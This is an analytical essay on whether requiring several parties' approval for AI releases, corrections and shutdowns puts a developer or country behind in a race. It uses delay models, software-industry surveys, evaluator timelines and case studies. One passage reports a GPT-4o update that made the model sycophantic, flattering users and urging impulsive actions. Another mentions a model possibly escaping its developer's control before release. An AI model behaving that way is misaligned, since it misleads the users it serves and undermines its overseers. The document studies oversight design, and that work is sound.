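# Does Requiring Several Parties' Approval Handicap an AI Developer or Country in a Race?

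## The objection that shared approval loses the race

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would let a developer release a system only after several independent parties had agreed to it. The main practical objection is that a developer or country that accepted such a rule would fall behind its rivals at every release, until it could no longer compete. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and needs the consent of three parties: a national regulator, an outside firm that tests models for dangerous abilities, and the government of an allied country. The testing firm agrees after two weeks and the regulator after five, but the allied government asks for one more test and does not agree until 1 May. A rival in another country, which needs nobody's consent, finishes a comparable model in the middle of March and immediately puts it on sale. By 1 May, the rival has had about six weeks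 of customers, revenue and experience of the model in use.

A keyholder is a party whose consent counts towards permission for an AI action, by analogy with a vault that opens only when two people turn their keys. The developer can be a keyholder too. Multi-party approval is any rule under which an action needs the consent of more than one keyholder, and under a k-of-n rule, at least k of the n keyholders must consent. The developer in the example works under a 3-of-3 rule, so any keyholder can block the release by refusing or not answering. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the release could have gone ahead in early April without waiting for the allied government's extra test. The approval delay, the time between the developer being ready and the required keyholders consenting, is two months under the 3-of-3 rule and five weeks under the 2-of-3 rule.

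Such a rule might also cover corrections, which are changes that remove a fault from a system already in use, such as rolling it back to an earlier version, patching it, retraining it or restricting who has access. Delay does a different kind of harm here, because the fault stays in place while the keyholders deliberate.

A lead is the number of months since the leader first had the capability that its follower has now. For example, David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimated in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, were about six months ahead of his institute's model. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it helps determine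 how quickly a follower can close a lead.

### Four premises

Set out in full, the objection has four premises.

1. Shared approval adds delay.
2. Delay costs ground.
3. The rule does not bind the rivals, and they will not slow down of their own accord.
4. Losing that ground is bad enough to outweigh what approval gains in safety.

The objection shows that accepting the rule is a mistake only if all of its premises hold. If the keyholders do their checking while the developer is still running its own tests, they can give consent on the day the model is ready, so the rule causes no delay. If consent does take two months but the developer spends them training its next model, its research may not be delayed even though the release is, so it is unclear how far the developer has fallen behind. If every rival has to wait the same two months, they all release later but in the same order. And if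 a rival does gain two months, the result may be no worse than a quarter of poor sales, which would be a small loss to accept for a rule that made a catastrophe appreciably less likely.

The objection succeeds only if the expected harm from losing ground is greater than the harm that approval prevents. If approval causes no delay, the delay does no harm, or rivals wait as well, there is no harm from lost ground to weigh. Otherwise, the objection depends on how large that harm is, so showing that approval brings some competitive disadvantage is not enough to show that anyone should refuse it.

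A leader can also lose ground without losing the race. If it were six months ahead and stood still for two months while its follower kept its usual pace, it would still be four months ahead. The follower could overtake it only if a single delay lasted longer than the lead or if delays added up from one release to the next. Delays add up only if waiting for permission to release one model also holds back work on its successor.

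The premise about rivals has a simple economic logic, which Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, set out for military uses of AI. They want institutions to hold a formal veto over the use and transfer of research, and they argue that without one, competitors undercut whoever shows restraint. In their toy model each actor chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1 and receives a payoff of

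β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

where r̄ is the average restraint of its competitors, β the advantage to be had from military work and funding, γ the reputational reward for restraint and κ its cost. The advantage in the opening term is greatest for an actor that shows no restraint among competitors that show a lot. Maximising the payoff gives r = (γ − βr̄)/2κ, so an actor's best choice is to restrain itself less as the others restrain themselves more. With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), restraint settles at 0.15 when everyone chooses in this way.

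Sahoo and colleagues assume that a binding veto raises every actor's restraint to the level the rule sets. The objection, however, concerns a rule that binds only one competitor. Their formula can be applied to that case too, at least with two actors. If one is held at a restraint of 0.375 or more, the other's best reply is no restraint at all. This result matches the objection's premise about rivals, but it follows directly from the shape of the opening term, which Sahoo and colleagues chose for illustration and did not estimate from any real developer's behaviour.

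### A firm and a country

The objection applies differently to a firm with domestic rivals than to a country with a foreign one. A single law can make all the domestic rivals wait. No legislature can pass such a law for both the United States and China, so their governments would have to negotiate a limit and each check that the other was keeping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that any such agreement needs "ironclad verifiability", or must be so limited that cheating could not bring a decisive military advantage.

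The stakes also differ for a company and a country. A firm that falls behind loses customers and perhaps its chance of a good stock-market flotation. If another American firm picks up those customers, the position of the United States relative to China hardly changes. A rule could therefore ruin the one company that adopted it while barely affecting the country. If the rule applied to all American developers, none would lose to another because of it, but all of them together may lose ground to Chinese firms.

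Smaller companies have the opposite worry. Bellamy told NPR, in a report carried by WKAR, that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a slowdown arranged privately by the big laboratories would "lock in the advantage" of the few with the most compute, capital and distribution. Four consumers of AI products have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. All of these complaints depend on the premise that a common slowdown preserves the leaders' position. This contradicts the claim that slowing down makes them lose it, unless an important rival stays outside the arrangement. That rival need not be foreign. The White House's plan for voluntary vetting of new models, for example, would exempt lower-cost open ones,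 as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

### Who makes the objection

In Washington, the rival that matters is China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the premise about rivals on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). He said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". According to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he seemed to have in mind Americans who object to data centres near their homes, and he was not obviously talking about safety rules. A week later he told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

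Between those two appearances, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the advance of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, responded on CNN the next day that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 15 September he said that a moratorium would mean "we will lose our edge to China". But he also told the same reporters that companies should slow down if they wanted to, and that "you need independent auditors", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). His position therefore leaves room for considerable outside scrutiny. An auditor who can inspect a model and publish its flaws, but cannot withhold consent, is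 not a keyholder and need not delay anything.

President Trump gave the shortest version of the objection when he said "whoever wins AI, wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) paraphrases him as adding that winning would itself help to address the risks. If the leader has the best chance of making the technology safe, then losing ground also reduces safety, which increases L for a reason that advocates of shared approval should care about. Trump did not say how winning would help. By 26 September he was comparing the warnings to "hoaxes", which amounts to setting S close to zero, and he promised that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes". His reason, quoted in Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), was that "we're leading China by a lot". That reason is in tension with the objection, because a delay of a given length endangers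 a large lead less than a small one.

These three were arguing against a moratorium, a pause, a slowdown or hurried legislation, not multi-party approval. Unlike a moratorium, an approval rule causes delay only to the extent that its keyholders are slow, so their argument applies to shared approval only if someone also shows that approval would take long enough to matter. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, came closest to the subject when he told the laboratories to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He meant that a company worried about its own models can act alone.

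Both American camps largely accept that rivals might not slow down. Amodei called the possibility that China would not do so the "toughest dilemma" in his own proposal. The US–China dialogue that Bessent described in November covers model testing and communication about serious incidents, but neither government has committed in it to slowing development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

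Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted several commentators in China who saw the quarrel as a disagreement about tactics and argued that both camps want to contain China and preserve American dominance. "No company will actually slow down," said Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, who thinks each company wants the others to slow while it keeps going. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Amodei's essay gives Qi's article some solid support, since it also asks Washington to tighten export controls on chips and to stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

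A state newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what Chinese developers would do if American ones waited for permission, but better evidence of how Beijing would receive an American offer of restraint. Ma makes the same forecast as Bessent with the countries swapped, and each forecast gives the other side a reason not to slow down if that side believes it.

### The evidence available

Full multi-party control of frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) hardly exists, so the record of countries with shared approval cannot settle the matter. Tam's *United States* explained that in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, federal safeguards were still voluntary in late November 2026 and the bills that would make them mandatory had not become law. The executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30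 days before other trusted partners receive it, and disclaims mandatory licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless called this "de facto" licensing, although the administration had not published the framework at the time. The White House accord that six companies have signed provides for outside auditors and internal controls, but the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, from 3 December, include no outside consent to a release. New York's law, in force from January 2027, requires developers to publish information and report incidents, but the duties listed in The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* do not include waiting for anyone's approval.

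The American proposal closest to a second key is a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review by the National Security Agency, which could be extended by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. This is in effect a 2-of-2 rule with the developer and the agency as keyholders, except that the developer may go ahead with the release if the government misses its deadline.

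It is fair to ask how fast a government keyholder could work, since the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The evidence on the four premises therefore comes from formal models of races, from partial regimes like these, and from pauses that developers chose for themselves. The pauses come closest to an experiment. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the heads of the two companies cited their own companies' pauses when they asked for stricter rules on 30 November. But a company that pauses by choice can pick its moment and resume when a rival draws near, which a company waiting for a regulator's signature can't do, so a voluntary pause probably sets a company back less than an approval delay of the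 same length would.

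## How an approval rule delays a release

How long a release waits depends on how fast each keyholder works, how many of them must agree, and whether they work one after another or at the same time. In an invented example, three reviewers work independently, and each takes 5 days on average to examine a model. Their review times follow an exponential distribution, so an unfinished review has the same chance of ending today however long it has already lasted. Most reviews are therefore short, but a few last for weeks.

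### Waiting for three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each takes an exponentially distributed time averaging 5 days. If they review one after another, the average wait is 15 days. If they all start together, the first answer takes 5/3 (1.7) days on average, because any of the three might give it. With two reviewers left, the second answer takes another 5/2 days, for a total of 4.2, and the last takes another 5, for a total of 9.2. If each reviewer approves with probability 0.9, all three approve in 0.9³ = 73% of cases, and at least two approve in 97%.

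| Rule | Average wait | Chance of permission |
|---|---|---|
| All three, in sequence | 15 days | 73% |
| All three, in parallel | 9.2 days | 73% |
| Any two of three, in parallel | 4.2 days | 97% |
| Any one of three, in parallel | 1.7 days | 99.9% |

These waits end when enough reviewers have answered, whether they approve or refuse. Under the 2-of-3 rule, one refusal means waiting for the remaining reviewer, so when two reviewers do approve, getting both approvals takes 5.0 days on average. Refusals add more delay under unanimity, where 27% of applications fail, though some of those refusals are the reason for having the rule. If the developer has to repeat the whole round after each failure, the average wait rises from 9.2 to 12.6 days, not counting time spent repairing the model.

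Requiring unanimity also means the developer must wait for the slowest reviewer. If one of the three reviewers takes 20 days on average instead of 5, the wait for all three rises from 9.2 to 21.7 days, while the wait for any two rises only from 4.2 to 6.1. But the 2-of-3 rule is faster because no single reviewer's approval is required. If only one reviewer knows much about biological weapons, the other two can approve a model that this one would have stopped.

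Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent. A complicated model slows them all, and reviewers who use similar tests tend to find (and miss) the same faults. In the extreme case, where all three always finish on the same day with the same answer, every parallel rule takes 5 days and approves the release 90% of the time. Correlation therefore reduces the delay and refusals that unanimity adds, but only because the extra approvals are less informative.

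A deadline removes the very long waits, but its other effects depend on whether a reviewer's silence counts as consent or refusal. If the three reviewers have 10 days and silence counts as consent, the average wait under unanimity falls from 9.2 to 7.3 days and no wait exceeds 10 days. However, in 35% of cases at least one reviewer has not finished by the deadline. If silence counts as refusal, those cases fail, and the developer has permission by the tenth day only 47% of the time.

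All of these figures assume that a reviewer can start on the day a model arrives. If the reviewer takes one model at a time and models arrive at random, every 10 days on average, the average time from arrival to answer rises from 5 days to 10. If models arrive every 6 days on average, it rises to 30 days. A small testing office that serves a whole industry could therefore cause long delays even though each review is short.

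### A late release or a slower developer

A developer might need four months to build each model and one month to get it approved. If it builds the next model during the review, it finishes models in months 4, 8 and 12 and releases them in months 5, 9 and 13. Each release is a month late, but the delay does not grow as long as each review ends before the next model is ready.

Now suppose the developer cannot start its next training run until the keyholders have approved the last model. Its cycle now lasts five months instead of four, so it advances at 4/5 = 0.8 of the speed of a rival with the same abilities and no approval rule. It falls another 0.2 months behind every month. In month 20, the rival releases its fifth model and the developer releases its fourth.

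A developer with a cycle of T months and a delay of d months that stops all work runs at T/(T + d) of its rival's speed. A delay of 9.2 days in a four-month cycle gives about 0.93. A one-month delay in a two-month cycle gives 0.67, so a fixed review period slows a developer proportionally more when its cycles are shorter. Most real cases would probably fall between a delay that only postpones the release and one that stops all work. For example, if half of the work can continue during a one-month approval in a four-month cycle, the speed is 4/4.5, or 0.89.

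Four months is a realistic interval, at least between releases. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published its reports on OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at intervals of 113 and 104 days in 2025, according to its list *Evaluation reports*. But a new release need not involve a whole new training run, so these dates don't show how often a rule on training would apply.

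An approval rule that covers only releases does not address the dangers that come before release. METR noted in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation that a model could speed up AI research, or escape its developer's control, before the public had access to it. A rule that covered training or internal use would address those risks, but it could also make a developer fall further behind every month, particularly if the developer uses each model to help build the next.

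### Evidence from ordinary software

Many software companies already require a change advisory board, usually a committee from outside the team that wrote the code, to approve changes before they go live. The survey for Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* gathered more than 9,200 responses from technical professionals in 110 countries. Respondents reported how often their organisations released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users (the lead time), how long it took to restore service after a failure, and how often changes failed.

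Organisations that required outside approval did much worse on the two measures of speed, release frequency and lead time, but approval had "no impact on restore times" and a negligible effect on the number of failed changes. Organisations whose technical teams reviewed their own members' work performed better.

Three of the researchers were more critical of outside approval in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they write that restore time was worse too and that outside approval was worse than having no approval process at all. The 2014 report doesn't support the restore-time claim, so the evidence that outside approval slows releases is stronger than the evidence that it slows recovery.

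DORA, the research programme that continued these surveys, examined the question again in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, which had almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organisations required formal outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, a group that typically took one to six months to put a finished change into use. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release bigger batches of changes less often, and that such batches fail more.

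This is fairly good evidence that approval of this kind causes delay, but weaker evidence that the delay does not improve safety. The respondents were not a random sample, and they were describing their own organisations. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases have gone wrong, so some teams may have heavy approval because they were already having problems. The surveys also count a change as failed when it breaks or degrades a service, which users notice quickly. That measure would miss some of the harm a frontier model can do, since a model can run perfectly and still help someone attack a hospital's network.

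DORA recommends that a colleague check each change before a programmer can release it, which is already a 2-of-2 rule. The surveys linked poor performance to late approval by people far from the work, not to requiring a second approver as such. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group, which suggests that part of the harm comes from uncertainty about the process.

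Change boards also reject few changes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, as quoted in High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), found that boards at the firms it examined approved over 90% of major changes, and that some rejected none in 2019. The boards may be rubber stamps, or teams may be fixing problems before they apply; either could explain the high approval rate. The three reviewers in the example also each approve 90% of releases, but under a unanimous rule they together block more than a quarter.

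### How long evaluators have had

Frontier developers already give outside evaluators access to some models before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get much less time, and that those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

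The fullest list of such periods is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled it with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. Its figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match those from Charnock and colleagues and from METR, but the other rows below are less certain.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time |
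|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
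| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 came closest to the European standard, since METR had access four weeks before the release, although its evaluation took three weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 was furthest from it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic could still release the model, but if Apollo had been a keyholder under a unanimous rule, the release would have had to wait. When evaluators without a veto are short of time, they test less thoroughly. If they had a veto, some of that shortage would delay releases instead.

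Even a two-week review may leave little time to test the right version of the model. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the later version was final. The next day, it said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Most of the results METR later published therefore date from after the bug notice, when the evaluation was more than half over.

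A keyholder who kept to periods like these and finished before the planned release date would add no delay. One who insisted on 20 business days with the final version, where evaluators now have a week, would add about three weeks. If the developer could keep working on its next model during that time, each release would be three weeks late, but the lag would not grow. If it had to stop work for those three weeks, a developer with a four-month release cycle would move at about 85% of the speed of an unconstrained competitor.

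### Ways to shorten the wait

The least disruptive way to shorten the wait is to have the keyholders work at the same time, which cuts it in the example from 15 days to 9.2. The developer gives up the chance for one reviewer to follow up what another has found. Governments may not agree to simultaneous reviews. According to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share their new models with the UK's institute until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official calling this the policy for "every new frontier model". The British institute holds no key, so the request affected its access but not the release date. If it did hold one, the same request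 would make its review wait until the American one was finished.

Review can also start before the model is finished. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company during development, could learn its systems and prepare their tests early, leaving only a final check for the days before release. But work on an early version may need repeating, as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation shows. Giving evaluators long access also takes up staff time at the developer, and evaluators who move between companies may carry confidential knowledge, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

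Evaluators may also lack independence. They may come to share a team's views after months of working beside it, and they often depend on the company for access and permission to publish. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from sharing conclusions based on confidential information about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR said it had changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An embedded keyholder would need stronger protection for its independence than METR had.

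More information can make up for some of the missing time. For example, Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators need fewer samples to reach a reliable result if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words. METR asks developers to fill in a checklist about how they trained and tested a model, and it said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence in the GPT-5 results. By the time METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could supply updated answers to an earlier questionnaire along with the model's unedited reasoning. But METR had not independently verified the assurances it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a keyholder who saves time by relying on such answers is trusting the party it is supposed to check.

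Deadlines give developers a date to plan around, which may matter more to them than a shorter average wait. But the reviews that run over are often the ones that most need attention, because a reviewer who has found something strange will want to investigate it. If objections took 15 days on average to establish, again with exponentially distributed times, just over half of them would arrive after a 10-day deadline. Default consent would count all of those reviewers as having approved. A right to one extension for a stated reason could let reviewers avoid this, but developers would wait longer in those cases.

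Keyholders could also approve whole classes of change in advance and save their time for the rest. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to identify risky changes and give them extra scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluators might need only basic access for a minor update, but much deeper access for a model with a jump in capability.

It is hard to decide what counts as minor. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because its time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. METR projected from the trend that the time horizon would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in the worst case. This was below the level at which METR thought the dangers it was studying would become serious, so it considered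 six more months of development along the same trend to be low risk.

A keyholder could turn a judgement like this into advance permission for any model that stayed on the trend. The permission would have to expire because, as METR acknowledged, a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could break the trend. Somebody would also have to check that each new model was on the trend, or a developer could pass off a large advance as an update. The two-week evaluation served as that check for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

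## Correcting, stopping and restarting under shared control

An approval rule that treated every action alike would make repairs wait as long as releases. Suppose a developer discovers that its AI system has started leaving a security hole in some of the programs it writes. If every response needed the consent of three keyholders, the developer would wait 9.2 days on average, as in the earlier example, before it could act.

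### Who pays for the wait

The quickest response is usually a rollback to the old version. The keyholders have little to examine because they have approved that version before, and the developer may lose little in the short run because it still has a product to sell. Until the rollback happens, customers keep receiving insecure programs and passing them on to people who never chose the system.

A patch leaves the model in place and changes something around it, for example by adding a filter that catches the faulty code. Here, too, most of the harm from delay falls on users. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the December 2023 recall of two million Teslas, a software update that added warnings and restrictions to a driver-assistance feature. Every car stayed on the road, so waiting for approval would have prolonged the danger to drivers and pedestrians without depriving owners of their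 cars.

Retraining changes the model itself and can take weeks. If the faulty version stays in service during that time, any further delay exposes users to the fault for longer. If the developer has already rolled back, users are safe from the fault, but delay harms the developer because it is selling an older model than it could.

The developer could also restrict access by turning off the programming feature or suspending some accounts. Imposing the restriction late hurts the people exposed to the fault, and lifting it late hurts the developer and the customers who lost access.

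A shutdown stops the system for everyone. The people exposed to the system again bear the harm from delay, but a hasty shutdown can also do harm. Perez recounts how firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, shut down a burning locomotive in 2013 and unknowingly cut off the air supply to the brakes of a parked oil train. The train rolled into Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends deciding in advance what to stop, who can authorise it and which functions must continue by other means.

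While a system is off, it can do no new harm, but each day spent waiting for approval to restart it costs the developer revenue and gives competitors time to take its customers. Requiring unanimous consent therefore protects users before a release or restart, but leaves them exposed while a correction or shutdown awaits approval. A single approval rule for all of these actions would either delay repairs too long or allow restarts too easily.

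### One overseer or all of them

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask who should be able to order a shutdown when several parties oversee one system. They suggest that perhaps some systems should require every overseer's consent, while others should let any overseer act alone. They do not say which systems belong in which group.

The rule for halting a system must balance wrong halts against missed emergencies. In a hypothetical example, each of three keyholders wrongly wants to halt the system in 2% of months and recognises a real emergency in time with probability 0.8. They judge independently, and restarting requires the consent of all three, which takes 9.2 days. If any of them can halt the system alone, a wrong halt occurs in 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of months, so the expected loss is 5.9% of 9.2 days, or about half a day a month.

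| Keyholders needed for a halt | Months with a wrong halt | Real emergencies halted in time | Expected loss from wrong halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 5.9% | 99% | 0.54 days a month |
| Any two | 0.12% | 90% | 16 minutes a month |
| All three | 0.0008% | 51% | 6 seconds a month |

Half a day a month is a little under 2% of the system's working time. If the system could cause a catastrophe, that seems a small loss in return for halting nearly every emergency instead of half of them, but it is probably too much for a system that recommends films.

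The expected time lost to wrong halts rises quickly with the number of keyholders. With ten keyholders, at least one wrong halt occurs in 18% of months, and unanimous consent to restart takes 14.6 days, so the expected loss is 2.7 days a month. Critch and Krueger warn that overseers who doubt the system, or disagree about whether it is working, might halt it so often that it becomes useless.

The figures also assume honest mistakes. Critch and Krueger describe two rival institutes, Alpha and Beta. Each gives the other some control over how it uses a new technology, so that neither has to fear the other's recklessness. Beta would then profit from halting Alpha's system without good reason. Alpha could retaliate, which might keep both honest, but only if both depend equally on their systems. Critch and Krueger would give such powers only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and make the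 powers revocable if an institution abused them or lost them to an intruder. They also see the danger of abuse as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

Some evidence suggests that missed halts are common. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. But a database of harms leaves out most wrong halts and the harms that timely halts prevented, so it can't show how many wrong halts a more permissive rule would add.

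### The restart rule

In the example, the halt takes no time, so the whole loss comes from the restart. If any two keyholders could approve the restart, the loss would fall from 0.54 to 0.25 days a month. If all three had to review it one after another, the loss would rise to 0.88. A developer that has agreed to make stopping easy should therefore care most about how it gets permission to restart.

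The restart rule can also undo the release rule. Suppose two of three keyholders approve a release over the third's objection. If any keyholder can halt the system and all three must agree to restart it, the outvoted keyholder can halt it the next day and keep it off. Keeping the system running then requires all three keyholders' consent, and the developer faces the same delay that the 2-of-3 rule was supposed to avoid.

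Halts in other industries have been much quicker than returns to service. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on the 11th, European regulators on the 12th and the American regulator on the 13th, all before anyone had established the cause. None of them needed the others' consent. The American regulator kept its order in force until November 2020, by which time it had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Twenty months was a very long wait for Boeing, but the halt was justified and much of the time went on repair and retesting. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 was far shorter, though the publicly available model still did not return worldwide until 19 days after the government's order.

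The damage from a halt can also continue after it ends. Perez notes that after the American government suspended deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Changing AI suppliers may be easier than moving an oil rig, so a long halt could permanently lose a developer some of its customers.

Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other AI governance instruments and found none that establishes who may authorise a system's return to service, or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a system's shutdown after a serious incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the system would stay off in the meantime. The bill sets neither a time limit for the order nor conditions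 for resuming. Perez proposes that emergency orders state both, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary.

If a halt by one keyholder expired after two days unless another joined it, the expected time lost to wrong halts in the example would fall from half a day a month to about three hours. However, in about 10% of real emergencies only one of the three keyholders recognises the danger, and that keyholder would have two days to persuade a colleague. Allowing extensions for a stated reason would help, as it would with slow reviews.

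The review needed before a restart also depends on whether the system has changed. After a false alarm, the developer is restarting the system the keyholders already approved, so they only need to confirm that the alarm was false. A system repaired after a real fault needs a review closer to the original one.

### A rollback by one company

OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows how fast a developer can act when it needs nobody else's consent. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched the early results over the weekend and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the instructions the model receives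 before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback.

The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April post in which Sam Altman wrote that free users had the old version back and paying users were still waiting. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time. If OpenAI had asked three keyholders on Sunday night for permission to change anything, and they had taken 9.2 days to give it, the faulty version would have stayed in use until about 6 May, with no benefit to users or to OpenAI's position in the race.

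The case is less reassuring about leaving corrections to the developer alone. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Public complaints gave the company good commercial reasons to roll the update back. If users had kept enjoying the flattery, those reasons would have been weaker, and an outside keyholder might then have needed the power to order a rollback the developer did not want, which is separate from the power to delay one.

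### A repair that had to wait

The Compound protocol, a program that lends cryptocurrency, is a much purer case of shared control because nobody owns the right to change it. Holders of a token called COMP vote on changes, and the program also pays COMP to lenders and borrowers as a reward. Proposal 62 took effect on 29 September 2021, after 729,781 votes in favour and none against. It gave voters more freedom in setting the rewards and fixed an old bug, but introduced a new one that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due.

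Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that first developed Compound, said that evening that no administrative control could stop the payments and that any change required a seven-day process, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Proposals needed two days of review, three days of voting and a final two-day wait before they could take effect. That wait, known as a timelock, was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*.

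Within hours users had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million. Leshner put the worst case at 280,000 COMP. But on Sunday 3 October, with the fault still in place, a routine function was activated and moved another 202,472.5 COMP into the leaking part of the program. That brought the total at risk to about 490,000 COMP, or $162 million, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot.

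The eventual loss was smaller than the $160 million that Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform’s Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* described as accidentally distributed. By 14 October, users had returned 163,000 COMP, left 130,000 unclaimed and kept about 200,000, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). At about $300 each, the tokens they kept were worth some $60 million. Deposits were never in danger, but other COMP holders bore the loss because their tokens made up a smaller share of those in circulation.

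Within hours of the discovery, a community member submitted Proposal 63, an emergency measure to suspend all COMP rewards. It won the vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken outside services that relied on claiming COMP. A more careful repair, Proposal 64, passed on 7 October. It was executed on 8 October according to Compound Digest, or 9 October according to Blockworks, so the fault lasted nine or ten days.

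The wait caused only part of the damage. Users wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP in total, including what they returned. They claimed 168,000 of that on the first evening, probably before any committee could have met. A power to stop the payments that night could have prevented the other 195,000 or so, more than half of the total.

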